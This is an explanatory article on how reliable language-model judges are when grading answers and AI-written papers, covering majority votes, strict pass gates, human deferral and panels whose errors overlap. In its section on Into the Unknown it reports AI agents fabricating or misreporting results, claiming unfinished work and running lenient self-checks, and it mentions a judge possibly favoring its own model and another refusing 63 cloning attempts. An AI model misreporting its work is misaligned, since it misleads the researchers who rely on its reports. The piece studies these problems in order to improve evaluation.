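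A judge's average false-positive rate isn't enough to predict the false-positive rate of a majority vote. Suppose a judge accepts three-quarters of the wrong numbers with probability 0.1 and the rest with probability 0.7, for an average of 25%. Putting 25% into the formula predicts that a majority of three will accept 15.6%. The correct figure is 21.7%, because voting lowers the acceptance rate for the first group but raises it for the second. With 11 runs the figure rises to 23.1%, and with more it approaches 25%. Extra runs eventually make this judge worse because, once nearly all the chance errors are gone, their main effect is to make the vote accept the second group more often.

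Yagubyan calculated how many runs a majority vote needs at temperature 1. A single run matched the judge's own verdict over 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took three runs on average, and reaching 95% took 11. For the less stable half of the tasks, 90% took 15 runs, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. The remaining mismatches only differ from the judge's usual verdict, although Yagubyan describes them as incorrect outcomes. If the judge usually accepts a wrong answer such as 42 kJ, a run that rejects it counts as a mismatch even though it is correct.

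A stricter rule, requiring all three runs to accept the number, reduces false positives at both ends of the table. A wrong value with a 70% chance of acceptance in each run passes 34.3% of the time, and one with a 10% chance passes 0.1% of the time. The rule also rejects more correct answers. If the judge accepts a correct value 95% of the time in each run, the rule rejects it about 14% of the time.

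### Sending doubtful grades to a person

When runs disagree, a grading system can hand the answer to a person instead of settling the grade by vote. At their strictest setting, Deng and colleagues kept a grade only if all ten runs agreed, and left the other answers for a person. They also tried looser settings, down to 55% agreement.

When the judge chose between correct and incorrect, moving from the loosest setting to the strictest cut the share of answers it graded from 98.2% to 85.6% and raised its accuracy on those answers from 77.4% to 81.1%. With five labels, the share fell from 92.8% to 54% and accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.1%.

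The gain looks smaller when counted in answers. Out of 1,000 answers with two possible labels, the loosest setting leaves about 222 wrong grades in place. The strictest setting sends another 126 answers to a person. The judge had graded about 66 of those correctly and 60 incorrectly, so about 162 wrong grades remain. With five labels, a person would have to grade 388 more answers, and about half of the wrong grades would remain.

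Deferring to a person when runs disagree is useful for errors on which the judge's verdict varies. If the judge accepts a wrong number with probability 0.7, ten independent runs will all accept it only 2.8% of the time, so the answer nearly always goes to a person. A majority vote would probably have passed it. But if the judge accepts the number with probability 0.99, all ten runs accept it 90% of the time, and the answer is then not checked by a person.

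The strict setting also sends a person many answers that don't need human review. If the judge has a 10% chance of accepting a wrong number in each run, it will accept that number at least once in ten runs 65% of the time, even though a majority vote would almost always reject it. A looser threshold sends fewer answers for review but lets through more of the errors that the judge repeats in most runs.

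Finding errors that the judge repeats on every run requires a check that doesn't rely on disagreement between runs. A program can compare the final value with a reference where one exists. Otherwise, a person can grade a random sample of the answers that every run accepted. If 5% of those answers are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong answer.

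## Verdicts that hang on a single criterion

One unstable verdict barely moves the total when a rubric averages many criteria, but it can decide whether the whole piece of work passes when every criterion has to pass. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, required every criterion to pass when grading scientific papers written by AI agents. Ten scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nine agents each wrote all 15 follow-up papers, 135 in total. The follow-ups had no published results to match, so the judge checked the papers against conditions the scientists had set.

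### Three conditions without averaging

The first condition is integrity. The paper must report only work the agent did, its numbers must trace to the agent's logs, and its description of the method must match the code. The second is completeness, which requires all the files the task specifies. The third is sufficiency, which requires the work to meet the standard the scientist set for a successful follow-up. A language model drafted the criteria for each condition, and the scientists made 112 edits to the drafts and the task instructions. The instructions gave the agents all the conditions in advance.

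GPT-6 Astra judged each paper four times, together with its code and logs. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a later study of misattributed numbers in the same 135 papers, each of the model's verdicts was pass, fail or undetermined, with a written justification and pointers to the evidence. A criterion counted as passed only if it passed in at least three of the four runs, so a tie counted as a failure.

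For each condition, the share of criteria passed is

p = (criteria passed) / (criteria that belong to the condition)

Strict grading requires p = 1 for all three conditions. Lee, Kim and colleagues also report a looser version that requires only p ≥ 0.9. Suppose integrity has 20 criteria and a paper reports 42 kJ when its log shows 4.2 kJ. If this error breaks one criterion and the paper meets the other 19, p is 0.95. The paper would score 95% on an average and pass under the looser rule, but it would fail under strict grading.

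The choice of rule made a large difference in practice. The table shows the results for integrity.

| Agent | Integrity criteria passed | Papers with at least 90% | Papers with all |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 13 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 9 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 9 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Each of the other six | 54.4 to 66.5% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

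The looser rule would have passed ten more papers, each with at least one integrity failure. The choice of rule also changes which agent comes second. Claude Opus 5.5 passed more criteria than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had fewer papers with no failures. No paper met all three conditions, and only one was both honest and complete.

### Numbers that contradict the agent's own record

Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check, often for more than one reason. 90 papers didn't match their code, 85 (nearly two-thirds of the 135) reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent hadn't completed.

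Comparing a paper with its log lets a judge check a number without knowing the right answer, but the logged number can be wrong too. In one follow-up on color perception, the agent had to calculate variance inflation factors, which measure how much the overlap between variables adds to the uncertainty of an estimate. The formula is 1/(1 − R²), but its code calculated 1/R². If R² is 0.9, the correct value is 10 and the code gives about 1.1. A paper that reported 1.1 would match its log. A criterion that compares the stated method with the code could catch the mistake, which is a good reason to require both checks.

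The judge, GPT-6 Astra, found no contradicted numbers in the 15 papers written by the same model. Those papers may be better, or the judge may have favored its own model's work. Comparing the agents' scores under a different judge would help separate the two explanations.

### Two judges and four runs each

To choose a judge, Lee, Kim and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grade the same 52 papers four times each. The table shows how often all four runs agreed.

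| Verdict | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single integrity criterion | 87.6% | 92.7% |
| Single criterion for the other two conditions | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| Paper passes integrity | 86.5% | 69.2% |
| Paper passes integrity and completeness | 100% | 78.8% |
| Paper passes all three | 100% | 98.1% |
| Overall grade | 86.5% | 57.7% |

Claude scored single criteria more consistently than GPT-6 Astra, but its overall grades were much less consistent. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade every time to 45 of the 52 papers, and Claude did so for 30.

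Simple arithmetic shows how steady criteria can produce an unsteady verdict. If each of 20 independent criteria is stable 95% of the time, all 20 are stable only

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or 36% of the time. The same calculation applies to a flawless paper. If the judge correctly passes each of its 20 criteria with probability 0.95, the paper passes a single strict grading 36% of the time. Requiring three passes out of four runs raises the probability for each criterion to 98.6%, and the paper then passes 75% of the time. Voting on each criterion before applying the gate therefore helps a good deal, but a quarter of flawless papers would still fail.

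GPT-6 Astra's verdicts on whole papers were steadier than its results on individual criteria would suggest. If 20 independent criteria were each stable 87.6% of the time, all of them would be stable for only about 7% of papers. But a change in one criterion doesn't change the verdict if the paper fails another criterion every time. Lee, Kim and colleagues suggest that GPT-6 Astra's disagreements were more often on papers that already failed elsewhere, while Claude's were more often on the criteria that decided the outcome.

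Suppose a judge detects any given fault in 90% of runs. A paper with five faults passes only if the judge misses all five, which happens once in 100,000 runs, so its verdict almost never changes. A paper with one fault passes in 10% of runs, and four runs fail to reach the same verdict 34% of the time. A strict gate is therefore most stable for the worst papers and least stable for papers with a single fault, such as one wrong number.

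The judges may also differ partly because GPT-6 Astra is stricter. Claude's runs gave different verdicts on whether 11 papers were both honest and complete, so each of those papers passed both conditions in at least one run. One paper passed all three conditions in at least one of Claude's runs. GPT-6 Astra passed none of the 52 papers on both honesty and completeness.

Lee, Kim and colleagues note that the 100% figures partly reflect this uniform rejection, and that consistency doesn't imply correctness. Shared failure can also make two different judges look more reliable. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges grade reports by three AI research assistants. The judges agreed most about the clearly weakest assistant, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, and least about the top-ranked one, at 0.40. The gap was wider on the most heavily weighted criteria, with a kappa of 0.64 for the weakest assistant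 and 0.31 for the top-ranked one.

### What the scientists could confirm

Lee, Kim and colleagues also compared the judge with experts. They gave each original paper's author three of the follow-ups, in random order and without the agents' names. The authors said whether each follow-up had met the goal, what major weaknesses a reviewer would raise, and how its quality and impact compared with the original. The researchers split the replies into separate criticisms and checked whether any criterion covered each criticism and whether the judge had reached the same conclusion.

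| Question to the expert | Criticisms | Covered by a criterion | Judge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it meet the goal? | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| What are the major weaknesses? | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| How do its quality and impact compare? | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The counts in the last two columns follow from the published percentages. The judge did best on the question the criteria were meant to answer. It did worst on quality and impact, where it matched fewer than half of the experts' criticisms. One expert objected that a paper summarized earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method. The judge had rated the paper highly on two related criteria because it included comparisons with earlier methods.

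This is useful evidence that the judge notices faults that experts care about, but it barely tests whether the judge also fails criteria that a paper meets. The comparison starts from criticisms, so a judge that failed every criterion would agree with every criticism the rubric covered. Under strict grading, one unfair failure is enough to reject a paper, so this error most needs testing.

The comparison is also weak evidence about wrong numbers. The experts received the papers and a form for their comments, but apparently not the logs, and without the logs they could hardly tell that a plausible number contradicted the record. The figure of 85 papers with contradicted numbers therefore depends mainly on the judge's assessment. The broader finding that the agents checked their work poorly has independent support. The researchers read the records of 64 attempts themselves and found overly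 lenient self-checks in 58. In one, an agent's program reported 41 of 41 runs complete because it took its list of runs from the schedule, which had left out four planned experiments.

### A second judge for cloning plans

A benchmark in biology combines a gate that a program checks with a judge's score. Molecular cloning means building a particular piece of DNA from existing pieces, and a plan with one incompatible step may produce nothing usable. In Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench-Cloning*, 15 of the 65 tasks ask an agent to design the DNA constructs for an experiment. A program checks the sequences, their sources and the construction route. On ten of these tasks, GPT-6 Astra also judges the written plan against a rubric, and the final score is

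final score = program's result × judge's score

An attempt's score is the program's result multiplied by the judge's score, and it must be at least 0.9 to pass. A design that gets zero from the program fails however persuasive its plan is, while the verdict on a design that passes the program's checks depends on the judge. Of the 142 attempts that passed those checks on the ten tasks, 34 fell below 0.9 because of the judge's score, including one that scored 0.88.

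Sivakumar and colleagues had a second judge, Claude Mythos 5.1, regrade attempts by six of the eight systems they tested. They gave it the private reference material but not the original outcome.

| Tasks | Attempts regraded | Same outcome | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with experimental records | 137 | 99.3% | 0.98 |
| Nine construction tasks | 250 | 84.4% | 0.65 |

The second judge disagreed with one outcome in the first group and 39 in the second. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that experimental data make grading easier, because the original outcomes came from different kinds of grader. A program alone grades five of the six tasks with experimental records, while all nine construction tasks also use a judge. The 99.3% therefore mostly measures agreement between a language model and a program, and the 84.4% includes disagreements between two language models about what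 counts as an adequate plan. The program-checked tasks may also have had clearer right answers, and the study can't separate the two effects.

By a count from the published results, the six systems passed 28% of their attempts on the tasks with experimental records and 31% on the construction tasks, so uniform failure doesn't explain the gap. However, the second judge refused to grade 63 of the 450 attempts under its own safety policy, and 43 of those refusals were on tasks with experimental records. Sivakumar and colleagues also caution that agreement between graders doesn't establish scientific validity.

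The program's gate also made mistakes. At the highest effort setting, the researchers reviewed 48 of 600 attempts and decided that 27 should pass its checks, mostly because the agent had recorded a valid design in a form the program couldn't read. Replacing a judge with a program removes the variation between runs, but someone still has to check the rejected attempts for correct work.

### A number that can't be outvoted

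One of the cloning tasks shows the advantage of a gate. The task is to design a set of constructs that distinguishes between two explanations of how a cell reads past a stop signal in a gene. Of 39 submitted sets, 38 had four of the five constructs right, but none included the fifth, a control needed to rule out one of the explanations. With equal weights, those 38 would score 80%. With the gate, they all fail, as a scientist planning the experiment would want. The gate also prevents a problem Yang and colleagues found with equal weights, where several minor criteria together outweigh an essential one.

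But a gate can reject work over a difference that hardly matters. One agent in *Into the Unknown* had to reproduce an average error of 0.354 or lower and got 0.358, with a standard error of 0.005. The result missed the limit by less than the standard error. A scientist who edited another task's instructions asked agents to say in advance how they would classify a value such as 2.04 ± 0.1 when the limit was 2. A numerical gate needs a tolerance set at least as carefully as an ordinary criterion's, because much more of the verdict depends on it.

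As a compromise, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 programming tasks, uses weighted criteria but caps the total score, for example at 60%, when an attempt fails a criterion that the task's author marked as essential. It also has gates that carry no weight, such as a requirement that the project's existing tests still pass. It doesn't rely on pass or fail alone because that would barely separate four of the models, which earned full credit on only 1.0 to 3.8% of runs.

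The table applies these options to the heating question, for an answer with perfect working and one point out of ten for the result.

| Treatment of the result | Wrong value, judge notices | Wrong value, judge misses it | Right value, judge rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point in ten | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Total capped at six | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Gate | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The stricter rules also raise the penalty when a right value is rejected, from one point under the first rule to four under the cap and ten under the gate.

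Much of the harm from strict grading comes from rejecting a paper if it fails any one criterion. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria, one of them for the headline number. The judge misses a wrong number 10% of the time and wrongly fails each criterion the paper meets 2% of the time, and its errors are independent. The table compares a flawless paper with one whose only fault is a wrong headline number.

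| Rule | Flawless paper passes | Paper with a wrong number passes |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 criteria | 67% | 7% |
| Any 18 of 20 | 99% | 95% |
| The number and at least 17 others | 97% | 10% |

Requiring a paper to pass all 20 criteria rejects a third of the flawless papers and catches only slightly more wrong numbers than the last rule does. The other 19 criteria can't detect a wrong number, so making them compulsory mostly adds chances to reject good work. In *Into the Unknown* there is a case for making more of them compulsory, because an invented experiment is as serious as a wrong value, but not every missing file is that serious.

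Under the last rule, 10% of papers with a wrong number pass because the judge misses the error. If a program checked the number without error, about 99% of the flawless papers would pass, and no paper with a wrong number would. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* already uses programs for most of its grading. Because of concerns about bias and reliability, it assigns only 0.85% of the benchmark's total weight to criteria judged by a language model.

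## Panels of judges that share an error

Grading an answer again with the same judge can't remove a mistake that the judge makes every time. In an example from *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), a judge graded one mathematical proof 16 times and always gave it the full seven points, although the human grade was five. A different judge might have detected what was missing. A panel helps when its judges tend to make their mistakes on different answers.

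### Three judges and one wrong number

Suppose three judges each accept 10% of wrong numbers, and a number passes if at least two of them accept it. If their errors are independent, 2.8% of wrong numbers pass, the same as for a majority of three independent runs of one judge. Three different judges can reach 2.8% even if each one accepts the same wrong numbers on every run, as long as the other judges reject them. If all three always err together, 10% pass, the same as with one judge. The middle column of the table assumes that the judges share a verdict half the time and decide independently otherwise. The last row assumes that each judge rejects 5% of right numbers.

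| Outcome | Independent | Shared half the time | Always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number passes, two of three must accept | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10% |
| Wrong number passes, all three must accept | 0.1% | 5% | 10% |
| Right number fails, all three must accept | 14.3% | 9.6% | 5% |

Researchers describe the overlap with the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. In the middle column, ρ is 0.5. The number of effective votes in a panel of n judges is

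nₑ = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

so three judges with a correlation of 0.5 have 1.5 effective votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, caution that this number measures how much independent information the votes contain and doesn't predict how accurate the majority will be.

### Many judges and few effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared the verdicts of nine models from seven families with the majority view of 100 people, on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. On one set of 1,000 items, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the items, while nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and about 29 of those answers were wrong.

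More judges would hardly have helped, because with the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured, even an unlimited number would have only about 2.6 effective votes (1/0.39). Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found between 2.0 and 2.2 effective votes in a panel of 32. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

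Stronger judges can share more of their errors than weaker ones. Hossain and colleagues had several panels choose the better of two answers in RewardBench, a general test set, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers safety. The accuracy figures are percentages.

| Panel | RewardBench, correlation | Average judge | Majority | PKU-SafeRLHF, correlation | Average judge | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
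| Five small open-weight models | 0.20 | 66 | 70.5 | 0.29 | 65 | 69.0 |
| Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 87 | 88.2 | 0.32 | 65 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 92 | 93.3 | 0.60 | 71 | 68.0 |
| All eleven | 0.19 | 78 | 91.5 | 0.25 | 67 | 71.3 |

Judges from different companies still made correlated errors. On RewardBench, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Voting raised accuracy by about four points for the small models but by only one point for these three. On the safety set, the three models' vote was three points less accurate than the models were on average. Part of the correlation between strong judges may come from wrong labels, since good judges would all disagree with those.

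The strong models shared few errors with the small ones (average correlation 0.07 on RewardBench), so the panel of eleven had the largest number of effective votes on both sets. Its majority vote was also the most accurate on the safety set, but on RewardBench it was less accurate than that of the three strong judges, because the small models made many more errors of their own.

### A different kind of judge with the same errors

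In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether judges that work in different ways are more likely to err on different answers. In September 2026, they compared TypeSafe's Jev, a decision model, with three language-model judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). A decision model returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no explanation. In October, they added a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider.

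All the judges judged the same 5,003 pairs of an answer and a criterion, taken from nine test sets with human labels. For two of the sets, HealthBench and a set of college chemistry answers, they decided whether the answer met the criterion. For the other seven, they mostly rated essays, dialogues and answers to questions on ordered levels.

To measure shared errors, Rao and Callison-Burch took the verdicts that Jev got wrong and counted how often the language models gave the same wrong verdict. Some repetition would occur by chance, especially if the judges are all lenient about the same criterion. So they also calculated how often each model gave that wrong verdict on other answers with the same criterion and human label. Suppose Jev marks an unmet criterion as met, and Gemini makes this mistake on 30% of the other answers that fail the criterion. If the two judges' errors were independent,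 Gemini would repeat Jev's error 30% of the time.

| Jev's errors | Language-model verdicts that repeat the error | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| All 92 on HealthBench | 55.8% | 27.5% |
| 12 of the most confident on HealthBench | 88.9% | 27.8% |
| 84 of the most confident on the other seven sets | 96.0% | 50.3% |

The 84 errors are Jev's 12 most confident errors in each of the seven sets with ordered levels. The median verdict of the three language models matched Jev's wrong answer on 82 of the 84 (98%) and was correct on only one.

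That figure applies only to errors that Jev made with high confidence. Across all Jev's errors on those seven sets, the language models repeated 58% to 68%, depending on the set, compared with an expected 27% to 54%. The human labels were also often uncertain. In the six sets with several raters per answer, the raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 confident errors. HealthBench gives firmer evidence, because the physicians agreed unanimously on 11 of the 12 confident errors there.

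The Decider shared fewer of its errors, but still many. The language models repeated 86.5% of its confident errors on the seven sets, compared with an expected 47.9%, and the median model repeated 73 of the 84. On HealthBench, they repeated the Decider's error in 13 of 18 verdicts where it had wrongly given credit, but in only three of 18 where it had wrongly withheld credit. The HealthBench figures come from 12 errors, so they only weakly suggest that judges share undeserved credit more often than unfair deductions.

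No panel in the study was significantly more accurate than its best single judge, though Rao and Callison-Burch chose that judge using the same answers, which gives it some advantage. On the chemistry answers, the median of the three language models was 2.8 points less accurate than Jev alone. Often at least one judge on a panel gave the right verdict, but voting did not identify which one. On one set of chatbot replies, the best judge was right 54.4% of the time, while at least one of four judges was right 68.5% of the time.

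Using the judges one after the other did little better. On HealthBench, Rao and Callison-Burch kept Jev's confident verdicts and sent the rest to Gemini, the most accurate single judge there. This method can be more accurate than Gemini alone only through the verdicts kept from Jev, which were 270 of the 406. Among these, Jev was right and Gemini wrong 18 times, while Gemini was right and Jev wrong ten times, a net gain of eight verdicts, or 2.0 points. The method's main benefit was that it cost about a third as much as using Gemini for everything.

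### A clearer rubric and the same distance from people

When judges disagree, the rubric may be unclear, and rewriting it might be an easy way to improve grading. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in October 2026 in *Agreement Without Alignment*. They fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests in a dated record before the main grading began, but didn't use an external registry.

Their method uses no human labels. A language model divides the rubric into small criteria, and five judges apply them to a sample of answers. The editor, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrites the criteria on which the judges disagreed most, using the disputed answers and the judges' reasons. Some rewritten criteria include examples of answers that pass and fail. As a control, the editor rewrites an equal number of other criteria, chosen at random, in the same way.

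Three of the judges were Claude models, and the other two were GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They graded news summaries (SummEval), health conversations (HealthBench) and dialogue replies (USR). Han and Kim measured agreement between judges with Krippendorff's alpha. They measured the judges' agreement with people differently for each dataset, so values in the last column can't be compared across rows.

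| Test set | Change in agreement between judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.005 |

Only the increase of 0.069 met the conditions that Han and Kim had set in advance. Rewriting randomly chosen criteria did not produce this increase, so choosing the disputed ones mattered. But the judges agreed no better with the experts who had rated the summaries, though the uncertainty range of −0.037 to +0.021 allows for a small improvement or a somewhat larger loss. The test on HealthBench was weak because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the answers.

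Rewriting an unclear criterion can make judges agree on the wrong score. Suppose a criterion says that the final value must be "approximately right", the reference is 4.2 kJ, and the answer is 4.6 kJ, which is 9.5% too high. Some judges accept it and others don't. An editor without human labels might change the criterion to "within 10%", and all the judges would then accept the answer. If the examiner had meant within 5%, the judges would all be wrong. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria, and a few human labels or the raters' original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

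Han and Kim also found a shared error while checking their judges. A HealthBench criterion requires that the response not ask the user any follow-up questions. They wrote a response that consisted only of follow-up questions, and both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna marked the criterion as met. Haiku's verdict contradicted its own explanation, which correctly described the response as failing. Although the two judges came from different companies, a panel of both would have been unanimous in the wrong verdict.

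### Where panels help

A panel can be a good choice for a developer who has no labeled answers and so can't tell which judge is best. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, found that several smaller models from different families judged better than a single large model across six datasets, at less than a seventh of the cost. According to Kohli, this doesn't conflict with his results, because a panel can beat the average judge without beating the best one.

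A majority vote also limits the influence of an unusually strict or lenient judge. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7% of a set of criteria, GPT-5.4 Thinking 53.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 63.5%, so a score from a single judge would depend heavily on which model the benchmark used. In *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, a panel of three inexpensive models passed a statistical test for replacing each of the human annotators. A panel of two of those models passed for only two-thirds of the annotators.

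Careful selection can improve a panel slightly. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two members with less accurate judges whose errors overlapped less. This raised the accuracy of the majority vote by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

The voting rule can matter more than the choice of judges. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback on students' programs. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four votes to reject were enough, the panel still rejected only 30.9% of the invalid feedback, while accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to choose this threshold, and their models are older than those in the 2026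 studies.

Variety can also come from the prompts. For the olympiad proof that a judge had overrated 16 times, the researchers asked the model to make the strongest case for each grade from zero to seven, then used an algorithm to choose among the cases. The algorithm chose five, which matched the human grade. It resolves ties in favor of the lower grade, so some of the improvement may come from stricter grading.

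### What a panel does with a wrong number

Neither the study of decision models nor the study of rubric rewriting is mainly about numerical answers, so the 55.8% on HealthBench is not an estimate of how often judges miss the same wrong number. How often they do probably depends on why they miss it. Without a reference answer, several judges can make the same wrong assumption, as may have happened with some of the 13 wrong physics answers that all five Durham judges accepted. When the prompt includes the correct value, a miss is more likely to be a slip in comparing two numbers, and different judges may slip on different answers. No study described here has measured this.

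A program that compares the final value with a reference makes different mistakes from a language model judge, such as extracting the wrong number from the answer. If a judge accepts 10% of wrong numbers, a program accepts 2%, and their errors are independent, both will accept only 0.2%. Two judges that each accept 10% would both accept about 6% if their errors had the 0.56 correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured. Requiring both the judge and the program to accept an answer also rejects more right answers, so a person should review the cases where they disagree.

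Han and Kim's method included a step to move suitable criteria from the judges to a program, but the editor found no suitable ones among the 75 criteria. The available programs checked for faults such as repetition and cut-off endings. None compared numbers, so the study provides no evidence for or against numerical checks. A program and a panel can still make the same error if both use a wrong reference.
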